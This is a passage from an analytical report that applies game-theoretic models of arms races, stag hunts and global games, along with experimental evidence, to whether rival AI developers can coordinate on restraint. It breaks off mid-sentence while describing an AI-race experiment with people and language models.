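Schelling (1958) asked a similar question about war in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. The text in a later edition, Schelling (1980), opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. It seems that a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself could grow with each round of suspicion.

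Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to players who calculate correctly, and his first model suggests that it can't. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so both hold back and the risk stays at 20%. If it is above 50% for even one side, both attack. Second-guessing therefore doesn't lead to an attack unless the original risk already justifies one for at least one side.

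The 50% limit is 1 − q\* for these payoffs. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) reaches the same limit in a model where each side is either normal or certain to be aggressive. At 15% danger with l = 10, normal developers can restrain as long as neither thinks the other is more than 37% likely to be an always-racer. The trust has to be mutual. If everyone knows that Lab A is normal, but A thinks Lab B is 40% likely to be an always-racer, A races. B can predict this, so it races even if it is normal.

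Schelling found ways that fear can reinforce itself. A householder who meets a burglar may shoot out of nervousness, and his nervousness frightens the burglar. A country that is more afraid of attack may accept weaker evidence that one has begun, which makes a false alarm more likely and gives the other side reason to lower its own standard. If a group decides by vote, and its members have different thresholds for attacking and don't always attend, a greater threat can make a vote to attack more likely. This last case could apply to a company's board as well as a government.

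### How a few always-racers can make everyone race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) shows how fear can spread without nervousness or false alarms. In its model, two countries decide whether to arm. Each knows its own cost of arming, c, but only the probabilities of its rival's possible costs. The costs are independent, so a country learns nothing about its rival's from its own. If we replace arming with racing, the payoffs are R = 0, P = −c and T = μ − c, with the same S for everyone. Here μ = T − P is what a racing developer gains when its rival restrains instead of racing.

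The worked model has exactly this form when losing is as bad as winning is good. At 15% danger with W = l = 10, μ is 8.5, S is −22 and c is 13.5. Now suppose that c varies between developers, because some leaders enjoy being first and others hate taking part in something dangerous. A developer whose cost is below μ gets more than 0 by racing alone, so it always races. Any other developer has to consider the probability p that its rival will race. Racing pays (1 − p)μ − c on average and restraint pays pS, so racing is better when

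**c < (1 − p)μ + p(−S)**

Suppose the possible costs are spread evenly between 8 and 19, which keeps the average at 13.5. Only 4.5% of possible rivals have a cost below 8.5 and always race, but a 4.5% chance of meeting one makes any developer with a cost below 9.1 race too. The share of racers is then 10%, which leads developers with costs up to 9.9 to race and raises the share to 17%. Over the next rounds it rises to 25%, 36%, 48%, 64%, 83% and finally 100%.

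Universal racing is therefore the only equilibrium, even though more than 95% of possible developers would prefer mutual restraint. Two developers with costs of 18 would each need to be only 30% confident that the other would show restraint, but they race because neither knows the other's cost. If they knew each other's costs, restraint would be risk dominant between them.

Racing spreads to everyone if a developer at any possible cost would race against a rival that races whenever its own cost is lower. Let F(c) be the probability that a developer's cost is below c. For racing to spread however small μ is, the requirement is

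**F(c) × (−S) ≥ c for every possible cost c**

Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. They also assume that every cost is below −S, so nobody restrains against a rival who is certain to race. When the condition holds, everyone races for any μ above zero. When it fails, some restraint is possible if μ is small enough. Costs spread evenly upwards from 0 always meet the condition. The spread from 8 to 19 fails it because nobody has a cost below 8, but everyone races there anyway because μ is as large as 8.5.

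The always-racers do little damage by themselves. Suppose that 4.5% of developers always race, as before, but all the others have costs between 11 and 16. The 4.5% risk would make a developer race only if its cost were below 9.1, and none of the others have costs that low. Racing therefore doesn't spread, and the other 95.5% can exercise restraint, although universal racing is also an equilibrium. Racing took over in the earlier example because there were always some developers slightly more reluctant than the ones already racing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's two-type model has no such developers, so restraint can survive a 37% chance of an always-racer.

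Two things can stop the spread even when costs vary widely. One is making a single developer's motives public. If everyone knew that Lab A's cost was 13.5, B would have no reason to race out of fear of A, so A would have to worry only about the 4.5% chance that B always races. A needs to be 63% confident that B will restrain itself and can be 95% confident, so A restrains itself, and so does B unless it is an always-racer. Opening itself to inspection therefore gives A a reason to trust B.

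The spread also stops if some developers would restrain even against a rival sure to race. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, analyze this case with costs of racing distributed uniformly from 0 to a maximum c̄. With μ = 1 and S = −22, everyone races if c̄ is 20. If c̄ is 25, 12% of developers would restrain whatever their rival did, and by the paper's formula only 25% race in the only equilibrium.

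### How talk can sort the types

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two sides talk before choosing. Both announce "Hawk" or "Dove" simultaneously, and neither message directly affects payoffs or binds anyone. Every type wants its rival to show restraint, so the tough types would like to pass as doves. They show that if tough types said Hawk and gentle types said Dove, a race would be certain.

Their solution has the toughest and the gentlest types say the same thing:

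- Very tough developers, with the lowest costs, say Dove and race anyway.
- Fairly tough developers say Hawk.
- Normal developers, with the highest costs, say Dove and restrain if they hear Dove in return.

If both developers say Hawk, both restrain, because the message shows that neither is the type that always races. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both race. If both say Dove, normal developers restrain and very tough ones race.

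A fairly tough developer says Hawk because it cares most about matching its rival. Saying Dove would make the rival more likely to restrain, but if the rival also said Dove, the developer would be unsure what it would do. Saying Hawk leads to more races but removes that doubt. Very tough developers race anyway, so they have no use for the information, while normal developers dislike racing enough that they would rather accept the doubt. Once the fairly tough developers have identified themselves, a gap remains between the very tough and the normal ones, and it stops racing from spreading just as the gap below 11 did.

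As μ approaches zero, the probability of mutual restraint in this equilibrium approaches 100%, whereas without talk it is zero. But the probability rises slowly as μ falls. The next table gives the solutions to their conditions for S = −22 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 20.

| μ | Always race | Normal developers | Chance that both restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 62% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 81% | 66% |
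| 0.01 | 0.05% | 93% | 86% |

Even when only one developer in 200 always races, a third of pairs fail to reach mutual restraint. No pair of cut-offs satisfies the conditions when μ is above about 2, and none does in the worked example either, where μ is 8.5 and costs range from 8 to 19. Talk of this kind therefore helps only if a racing developer gains very little from its rival's restraint, but it gains a lot in a contest where the first system decides the outcome.

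The result is compatible with Aumann's argument about promises, because a Dove message is far from reliable in this equilibrium. When μ is 1, 30% of the developers that say Dove are very tough ones planning to race. The message still conveys some information, because the fairly tough types don't send it. They admit to being hawks because they want to learn from the other developer's message, whereas Aumann's speaker has already decided to race and has no use for that information. There is also always an equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages.

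Baliga and Sjöström match the three strategies to historical cases. Churchill's proposal of a naval holiday for 1913 was a sincere dove message, and Germany answered with a hawkish one. Hitler was an insincere dove when he accepted limits on the German fleet in 1935. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the strategies but don't test them, since anyone can assign a leader to a type once the outcome is known.

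### Why the lone restrainer's payoff matters

The payoff S can determine whether both sides restrain, even though neither receives it in an equilibrium where both do. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows this for two armed groups. In each period, both groups choose between peace and attack, and the first attack starts a war. In this report's terms, R is the value of permanent peace, and the other payoffs are T for a surprise attack, P for a simultaneous attack, and S for being attacked while peaceful.

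If both groups know all the payoffs, peace is possible whenever R is at least T. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then give each group slightly noisy private information about the value of peace. As in the global game, peace between equal groups now survives only if R − T is greater than P − S. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call the temptation to attack a peaceful neighbour predatory and the temptation to attack an aggressive one preemptive. The preemptive temptation, P − S, still matters even when the noise is so small that surprise attacks almost never happen.

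More weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone, so T, P and S all fall. Under complete information, only the fall in T matters, and more weapons always help keep the peace. With private information, they help only if T + P − S falls. If they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, P − S can grow enough to outweigh the fall in T, and peace breaks down.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons fuelled civil wars in Africa. Who strikes first matters little when there are enough nuclear weapons, but it can matter a great deal with guns. In the published version, *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), weapons also help peace at some levels and harm it at others.

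The same distinction applies to AI developers. The next table starts from the worked model at 20% danger with l = 10, and R stays at 0.

| Case | T | P | S | Critical belief q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked model | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| Catastrophe twice as bad (C = 180) | −28 | −36 | −44 | 22% |
| Race hurts a lone restrainer most | −12 | −22 | −36 | 54% |

A worse catastrophe resembles the nuclear case. It lowers T, P and S equally, so P − S doesn't change and restraint becomes easier. In the last row, racing developers might use their systems to attack other companies' networks, and the developer that held back has the weakest defences. T falls from −10 to −12, so racing alone is less attractive, and mutual restraint would be safer if each side were sure of the other. But S falls by much more, so racing becomes risk dominant.

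A leader's risk of losing power can lower S further. *The Hobbesian Trap* describes governments whose leaders lose power only if they hold back while the other side attacks. In that model, these governments are more warlike than dictatorships or full democracies. If the head of an AI company would lose a job worth 5 for restraining while the rival raced, S would fall from −26 to −31 and the critical belief would rise from 44% to 57%.

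Outside help can raise S. If both groups know all the payoffs, a promise that peacekeepers will arrive late in a war encourages attacks, because the attacker expects a shorter war as punishment. If the groups have private information about their payoffs, the same promise can help keep the peace, provided it helps the victim of a surprise attack enough. For AI, this favours remedies that specifically protect a party that holds back while its rival races over remedies that make every race less painful.

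Unequal strength can also help. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that a large military advantage can remove both sides' reasons for a preemptive attack, although the weaker side still needs enough weapons to deter an unprovoked one. In the worked model, a lead helps because the weaker developer has less to gain from racing. At 15% danger, racing is risk dominant between equals. If one developer would win a contested race 95% of the time, the other needs to be only 15% confident that the leader will restrain itself in order to do the same. The leader needs to be 76% confident in the other, and because the two figures add up to less than 100%, restraint is risk dominant. This assumes that a leader that stops alone loses its whole lead, and that the other developer wouldn't use the pause to catch up.

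### What these models leave out

Baliga and Sjöström's players all know how costs are distributed, as if they had a long record of similar rivals. There are only a few leading AI developers, so nobody can measure whether 4.5% of them would always race, or how many are close to doing so. The developers may also disagree about the distribution. Their costs aren't independent either, since they compete for the same staff and investors. This last problem may matter less, because Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold under a shared influence if enough private differences remain.

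Each player's motives are also fixed before the game begins. But a company can replace its chief executive, and a country can elect a new government. Suppose a developer is certainly normal today, but each year there is a 5% chance that an always-racer takes charge and stays. After ten years, the chance that an always-racer is in charge is 40%, above the 37% that normal developers can tolerate at 15% danger. Knowing today's leaders well would therefore not be enough to support a ten-year commitment without review.

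Fear can also lead to restraint. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that expecting aggression makes a player more aggressive when conflict does little harm to the players and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise it makes the player hold back. AI developers could be in either position, because the advantage of being first and the harm from a race may both be very large.

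Two developers that trust each other completely may still have to worry about a third that never joins their agreement. Schelling gives the example of two armed watchmen patrolling the same building. Both would be safer if they agreed to be slower to shoot, but the possibility of a burglar gives each a reason to stay ready. An AI developer outside the agreement gives the other two a similar reason, and nothing they tell each other about their own motives can remove it.

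An outsider can also provoke conflict without building anything. Baliga and Sjostrom (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, add an extremist who can only make a public statement. *The Hobbesian Trap* explains how this works when the extremist favours aggression by one side and knows that side's true costs. He makes a provocative statement only when that side is wavering and the statement will tip it into attacking. Both sides then attack, each because it expects the other to. His silence is alarming too, since it may mean that the side he favours is already aggressive enough to attack without encouragement. Both sides would be better off without him, but neither can safely ignore him while it expects the other to react.

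## Restraint among more than two developers

With three or more developers, how much each one must trust the others depends on how many must take part for restraint to work. Restraint may work only if everyone joins, as in the worked model, where a single racer is enough to cause the danger d. It may work once enough developers join, for example if only four of six companies could finish a dangerous system before a pause ends. Or each developer that restrains may help a little, for example if every lab runs a separate risk of an accident.

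### When everyone has to join

Suppose there are n developers, and each restrains with probability x, independently of the rest. The chance that all n − 1 others restrain is x multiplied by itself n − 1 times, so restraint is the better choice when

**x^(n−1) ≥ q\***

At 15% danger with l = 10, q\* is 63%, so each of five developers has to be 89% confident that each of the other four will restrain. A developer that is 90% sure of each rival would restrain in a group of five but race in a group of six.

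This calculation uses the same loss from restraining whether one rival races or all of them do. In the worked model, joining a race is worth less when more developers are in it, because they share the chance of winning. With five developers, accounting for this lowers the required confidence only from 89.1% to 88.6%.

The formula takes x as given. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, derived each player's beliefs about the others from small private errors, as in their two-player result. If the errors are in estimates of the danger, a developer whose estimate is at the switching point is equally likely to hold any rank among the n estimates. The others restrain only if their estimates are higher, so every number of fellow restrainers from 0 to n − 1 has probability 1/n. All of them restrain with probability 1/n, so restraint is the better choice at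 the switching point only if q\* is 1/n or less.

| Developers | Confidence needed in each other developer if q\* is 63% | Highest q\* at the switching point | Danger at which q\* is that low (l = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 50% | 18% |
| 3 | 79% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 89% | 20% | 36% |
| 10 | 95% | 10% | 53% |

Racers share the chance of winning, which matters more when there are more than two developers. Accounting for this lowers the level of danger at which developers switch to restraint, from 36% to 28% for five developers and from 53% to 35% for ten. Universal racing also remains an equilibrium, as it does with two developers.

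### Why the two calculations differ

The first calculation fixes q\* and solves for how much trust restraint requires, while the second fixes the belief at the switching point and solves for how low q\* must be. They also differ in whether the developers' choices are linked.

At the switching point, each rival has an even chance of restraining. If four rivals decided independently, all four would restrain with probability 1/16, or about 6%. In the global game, the probability is 20% because all the estimates depend on the same true danger. If one rival's estimate is higher than the developer's own, the developer's is probably too low, so the other rivals are more likely to restrain too.

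The two calculations give the same result if x is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the developers act independently once x is fixed. The average of x^(n−1) is then exactly 1/n.

Van Damme and Carlsson also give a case in which independence is the right assumption. Each hunter has a small chance ε, independent of the others, of meeting a hare so tempting that he leaves. Hunters who aren't tempted can still hunt stag as long as (1 − ε)^(n−1) is at least q\*. In AI, a change of chief executive might tempt one company to leave independently of the rest, while a new result about the danger would affect every company at once. If q\* is 63%, five developers can maintain restraint as long as each has at most an 11% chance of leaving for private reasons. Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between the two kinds of doubt has to depend on the context.

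*Equilibrium Selection in Participation Games* (Frankel 2024) compares seven theories of which equilibrium players reach. In each theory, players act as if they held a fixed belief about how many others will take part. For five developers who must all join, some of these beliefs give the following limits.

| Belief about the other four | Highest q\* at which restraint is selected |
|---|---|
| Each restrains with an even chance, independently | 6% |
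| Middling numbers are the most likely | 14% |
| Every number is equally likely | 20% |
| Even odds that all restrain or none does | 50% |
| All restrain | 100% |

The independent even chances come from Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model of learning with mistakes, and the equal chances come from global games. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance gives a limit of about 28%, because it assumes that each rival restrains with probability 1 − q\*, and all four must restrain. With two developers, all of these beliefs give a limit of 50%, except the belief that everyone restrains. Risk dominance therefore looked like a solid prediction for two developers because the theories agreed, but they no longer agree when there is a third.

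Most earlier results also assumed that restraint becomes steadily more attractive as more developers restrain. This assumption fails in the worked model with three or more developers, because a developer loses more by restraining against one racer than against four. Frankel needs only a weaker condition: if restraint is the better choice when some number of others restrain, it is never the worse choice when more do. The worked model meets this condition.

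### When enough developers join, or each helps a little

Developers need much less trust in each other if restraint can work without all of them. Suppose any four of five developers are enough, so that each needs three of the other four to join it. With q\* at 63% and independent choices, a developer needs to be only 69% confident in each of the others, compared with 89% when all five must take part. If any three of the five are enough, it needs only 46% confidence, which is less than when there are two developers and both must take part. Under the global-game belief, the highest q\* at which developers choose restraint is 20% when all five are needed, 40% when four are needed and 60% when three are needed.

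These figures assume that a developer still prefers restraint when the others have already reached the required number. If a fifth developer would rather race once four others have stopped, it has a reason to leave, and that reason grows stronger the more it trusts the others to stop. An assurance contract can fix the required number in advance, but it cannot by itself make a low number safe.

A larger group can also make cooperation easier. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026) found this in *Group size as selection device* for players who don't know how many others there are. In their example, people consider subscribing to a language platform that is worth joining if at least one other person does. Staying out is worth 0.6 and a successful subscription is worth 1. One person in seven always subscribes and one in seven never does. If the expected number of people is below about 1.07,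 everyone else stays out. If it is above about 6.4, everyone else subscribes. In between, either outcome is possible, but if people have slightly imprecise information about the expected number, only one outcome remains, and they subscribe if the number is large enough.

A larger group helps here because one companion is enough, however many people there are. But with AI, each new company able to build a dangerous system usually adds to the number that must hold back.

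When each developer's restraint helps a little, the number of developers may not affect the trust required. Suppose the advantage of restraint over racing rises in equal steps, from −8.5 when no one else restrains to 5 when everyone does. A developer then has to expect 63% of the others to restrain, whether there are two developers or twenty. Morris and Shin likewise describe a many-player version of their investment example that has the same switching point as the two-player version.

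But more developers can change the payoffs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that each add to the industry's risk and compete for a commercial prize. A lab bears only part of the harm from its own speed, but keeps the better odds of winning. In the model, a racing lab accepts an extra month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated risk by at least 5.0 percentage points when there are two labs, 8.3 when there are three and 10.6 when there are four. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the threshold is 0.25 points. At the pace set by the common rule, each lab would gain by speeding up even if it trusted the others not to, so the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game.

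### Whose confidence counts most

Real developers differ in size and motives. In *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, Sákovics and Steiner (2012) study a project that succeeds if enough people join. Some people's participation counts for more than others', and each person has nearly exact private information about how much participation is enough.

In the terms used here, a developer's stake in what the others do is

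**b = (R − T) + (P − S)**

This is the denominator of the critical belief, which is therefore (P − S)/b. Under Sákovics and Steiner's main formula, players coordinate on restraint when the share of total influence required is below 1 minus the average critical belief, with each player weighted by its influence. If the average is 60%, restraint succeeds when it needs less than 40% of the influence.

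The players who matter most have a lot of influence and a small b, so their choices affect others strongly but depend little on what others do. In shopping malls, for example, department stores bring in customers for the smaller shops but depend less on their neighbours, and mall owners give them large rent discounts. Large costs, a larger group or better information do not make a player more influential in this model.

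The influence-weighted average of many players' beliefs about the others is fixed, just as two developers' probabilities at their switching points must add up to 1. Helping one group to restrain with less confidence therefore lets the other players be more optimistic, so it is best to leave the doubt with the players who are least sensitive to it.

The next table applies this to a made-up industry of two leading labs, four followers and two open-weight developers, which publish their trained models for anyone to run. The groups put the danger at 20%, 15% and 11% respectively, and all have l = 10. The last column shows how far the average critical belief falls if a single developer's payoff from restraint rises by 1, a tenth of the prize.

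| Developer | Influence of each | b | q\* | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 30% | 18 | 44% | 1.7 points |
| Follower | 5% | 13.5 | 63% | 0.4 points |
| Open-weight developer | 10% | 9.9 | 90% | 1.0 points |

The average is 57%, so restraint succeeds if it needs less than 43% of the influence. The leading labs matter most, but this depends on their motives as well as their size. If they feared losing as much as they feared a catastrophe (l = 90), b would rise to 50 and the effect would drop to 0.6 points. An open-weight developer would then matter more than a leading lab with three times its influence, which is relevant to deciding whom to compensate for restraint.

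The application depends on assumptions that may not hold. Sákovics and Steiner assume that every player is small, whereas one leading lab could decide the outcome alone. They also assume that everyone knows the others' payoffs, and that more restraint by others never makes a player less willing to join, but a follower may see a leader's pause as a chance to catch up. The influence figures are also hard to justify, particularly for open-weight developers, whose releases may speed up many uncounted companies. If restraint fails whenever anyone races, the required share is 100% and any average above zero is too high.

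### Can the leaders restrain without the rest?

Two developers that share a lead may be able to form their own assurance game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. When they are level, both pause unless their capabilities are too far above what is safe, in which case both race.

A follower outside the agreement makes this harder. Suppose the follower never restrains, and wins with probability f if both leaders restrain. If either leader races, a leader wins. R then changes from 0 to fS, because losing to the follower is as bad for a leader as losing to the other leader.

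| Follower's chance f | q\* at 15% danger | q\* at 20% danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 44% |
| 10% | 75% | 52% |
| 20% | 93% | 63% |
| 30% | None (prisoner's dilemma) | 78% |

At 15% danger, the leaders' assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once f is above about 23%. At 20% danger, it remains an assurance game until f reaches about 38%.

The follower doesn't change S, since a leader that restrains alone loses anyway, but it can lower T, because a leader that races alone may still lose to the follower. If the follower would win 10% of the races that leaders enter, then at 15% danger and f = 20%, q\* drops from 93% to 77%. A dangerous follower therefore makes both racing and restraint less attractive to the leaders, but it usually affects restraint more, because pausing gives the follower time.

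How long a follower needs to catch up depends partly on the leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. When the leader stops, the follower has fewer of these discoveries left to learn from as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that f could be small for a short pause and grow as the pause continues. Leaders could keep f small for longer by guarding their discoveries.

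Slowing down without stopping can backfire. In the same scenario, some rules that reduce the leader's own risk increase the world's risk, because they delay the leader mostly in the last and most dangerous stage, when the follower can catch up.

The outsider may also change its speed. In Gan's model of competing labs, when one of N equal labs slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. That multiple is zero for two labs, three for three labs and eight for four. So if one of two labs slows slightly, the other always slows too, but in a larger group the others may speed up.

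Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it covers only safety controls and audits, not the speed of development. In Gan's model, safety requirements alone reduce the risk without slowing the race. When every lab must use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but the share used to make models more capable rises from 50% to 75%.

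## How people and AI models play coordination games in experiments

For more than thirty years, economists have paid students to play stag hunts and similar games, usually without letting them talk first. The students' choices can be compared with the theory's predictions about the number of players, the critical belief and small private doubts. More recently, researchers have given people and AI models the same kinds of choices in stories about AI.

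### Large groups and pairs

The best-known of these experiments comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoff in dollars per round:

**0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)**

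Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 got only $0.10. Any outcome in which everyone chooses the same effort is an equilibrium.

If players consider only efforts 7 and 1, then R is 1.30, S is 0.10, and T and P are both 0.70, so the critical belief is 50%. With two players, neither choice is risk dominant. In a group of 15, a player who thinks the others choose independently must be 95% sure that each of them will choose 7 before choosing it too.

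Seven groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates played ten rounds. Their first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72% of players chose an effort of 1. The lowest effort in a group never rose above 4. The students seem to have understood the game, because when the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 84% chose 7 in the first round and 96% by the fifth. When the cost returned, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

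Some of the same students then played in pairs, with the same payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds, even though they had just watched a large group fail. Those who got a new partner each round showed no clear trend, which is unsurprising with a critical belief of 50%. Crawford thinks the fixed pairs differed because players chose high efforts partly to influence their partner's next choice. Having few developers may therefore help mainly if they deal with each other repeatedly.

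In another version, with groups of nine, payoffs depended on the median effort instead of the lowest, so one cautious player could no longer spoil the result. These groups almost always settled at their first-round median. In the large groups whose payoffs depended on the lowest effort, effort always fell, regardless of where it started.

### Stag hunts with different payoffs

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) collected data on 970 people from eight earlier stag hunt experiments. Participants played in pairs, changed partners between rounds and could not communicate. In the two games where stag was risk dominant, nearly everyone chose it by the eighth round. Where hare was risk dominant, the share choosing stag ranged from 0% to 100% across sessions, so risk dominance was a poor guide to what a particular group would do.

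Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck's 2001 experiment shows that the critical belief doesn't fully explain how people play either. All three of its games had a critical belief of 80%, and 64 students played each game for 75 rounds. The games differed in the ratio of what a player lost by hunting stag alone (P − S) to what each player gained when both moved from hare to stag (R − P). This ratio was 0.36 in the first game, 0.8 in the second and 8 in the third. By the eighth round, 71% chose stag in the first game (a figure that includes a later experiment with equivalent payoffs), 55% in the second and 31% in the third. In the worked model at 15% danger, the ratio is 0.63 with l = 10 and 0.89 with l = 90, which is closer to the first two games than to the third.

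Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) changed the payoffs slightly from round to round and scrambled the labels, so that players never faced exactly the same game twice. Their groups tended to settle on stag, even in games where hare was risk dominant. People may therefore learn a general habit of choosing the better equilibrium, rather than learning what to do in a particular game.

To vary the payoffs more systematically, Dal Bó and colleagues had 70 Brown University undergraduates play 16 stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each time. R was always 90 and P was always 60. The table shows the share who chose stag in the last round, with the critical belief in brackets.

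| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T = 25** | 97% (24%) | 96% (32%) | 91% (38%) | 57% (43%) |
| **T = 45** | 96% (31%) | 80% (40%) | 40% (47%) | 19% (53%) |
| **T = 65** | 84% (44%) | 36% (55%) | 20% (62%) | 10% (67%) |
| **T = 85** | 50% (80%) | 21% (86%) | 11% (89%) | 9% (91%) |

In every row and column, fewer players chose stag when the critical belief was higher, as the theory predicts. But they did not switch sharply from stag to hare at a critical belief of 50%. Only 40% chose stag in a game with a critical belief of 47%, where it was risk dominant, while 50% chose it in a game with a critical belief of 80%. When two games have similar critical beliefs, players generally chose stag more often in the one with the higher S. For example, with critical beliefs of 44% and 43%, the shares choosing stag were 84% when S was 40 and 57% when S was 10. Players seem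 to have given the payoff from being let down more weight than it has in the formula.

Setting mutual restraint at 90 and mutual racing at 60 puts the worked model on the same scale. At 15% danger with l = 10, T is then about 79 and S about 41. Racing is risk dominant at these payoffs, but they fall between those of two games in which 84% and 50% of students chose stag. With l = 90, T is about 87 and S about 33, close to games in which 21% and 50% chose stag. If developers behaved like these students, many would restrain at 15% danger, but fewer would if they greatly feared losing.

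These percentages also depend on the setting. Other students, who played just one of the 16 games per round, chose stag more often. In the game with T = 65 and S = 20, the share of them choosing stag reached high levels, compared with 20% of those playing all 16. Results could also differ widely between sessions that used the same games. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10, more than 90% chose stag in one session and fewer than 20% in another.

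Attitudes to risk don't explain the results. Dal Bó and colleagues paid another group in chances of winning $35 instead of points worth money, a method meant to make people act risk-neutral. By the last round, this group's choices did not differ significantly from the first group's in any of the 16 games.

In a separate test of Aumann's argument about promises, one-way written messages usually led pairs to the better equilibrium of a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, players generally signalled that they would cooperate but rarely did.

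### Tests of the global games result

According to the global games result, only one outcome should remain when each player's information about the payoffs is slightly noisy and private. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested this with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In each session, 15 people chose between a sure payoff, either 20 or 50, and a risky option that paid Y if enough others chose it and nothing otherwise. Y varied between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people were needed. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each person saw a private number within 10 of it.

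The risky option corresponds to restraint, which is worth more when the danger is greater, but only if others join. Most students chose the risky option when Y was above some threshold and took the sure payoff otherwise. The next table compares the predicted thresholds with the average level of Y at which the risky option began to succeed. In the "harder" version, the risky option needed more people to succeed at any given Y.

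| Sure payoff | Version | Best threshold for the group | Global game prediction | Observed, private information | Observed, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Easier | 20 | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| 20 | Harder | 20 | 42 | 44 | 40 |
| 50 | Easier | 50 | 61 | 53 | 52 |
| 50 | Harder | 50 | 66 | 55 | 53 |

The theory correctly predicts that the threshold rises when the sure payoff is higher or when more people are needed, but it is less accurate about how high the threshold is. In the harder version with private information, the theory predicted that raising the sure payoff from 20 to 50 would move the threshold from 42 to 66, but the observed threshold moved only from 44 to 55. With a sure payoff of 50, the students were much more willing to rely on one another than the theory predicts.

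Public information made little difference. Thresholds varied about as much between sessions under public information as under private information, although public information should have made results harder to predict by allowing a wide range of thresholds, from 20 to 76 in the harder version with the lower sure payoff. On average, thresholds were about 2.5 points lower when everyone saw Y, so the risky option succeeded slightly more often. The published article, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), also reports only small differences between the two conditions.

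This suggests that private doubts about the danger may do less damage among AI developers than the theorem implies. The students' private information contained quite large errors, yet they still often chose the risky option below the predicted threshold. Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter also found no significant difference between public and private information, but their players converged on the global game's prediction. In their game, the predicted choice also had the best worst case, so players who simply wanted to play safe would have made the same choice.

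Szkup and Trevino (2020) varied the precision of players' private information. As the information became very precise, players approached the efficient threshold instead of the risk-dominant one that the theory predicts. Their stated expectations of others were too optimistic when information was precise and too pessimistic when it was poor. Better measurements of AI danger could therefore encourage restraint by making each side more confident in the other, even though in the theory precision by itself does not increase that confidence.

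*Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004; journal version 2009) measures strategic uncertainty directly, by having people choose between various sure payoffs and an option whose success depends on what others choose. The sure payoff at which a person switches shows how much the uncertain option is worth to them. The same people also valued an ordinary lottery, so the researchers could compare uncertainty about other people with uncertainty about chance. Risk aversion was related to how people played, unlike in Dal Bó and colleagues' stag hunts. The best response to people's actual choices was close to the global game solution, so a single player may do well to follow the theory even where it describes the group badly.

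Global games theory may be less useful when players differ, as AI developers do. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, used games in which players had different payoffs. A simpler rule predicted individual choices better than the global games calculation. It assumes that every share of the other players is equally likely to join, and picks the best reply to that assumption. The two methods agree when all players have the same payoffs.

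### An AI race played by people and language models

Domingos and Han designed an experiment in which two people act as companies in an AI race. In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated it with language models and compared the results with data from 341 human participants (*Humans Are More Diverse*).

In each round, both companies choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins 100, or the two split it if they are level. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including what it earned along the way. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or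 90%.

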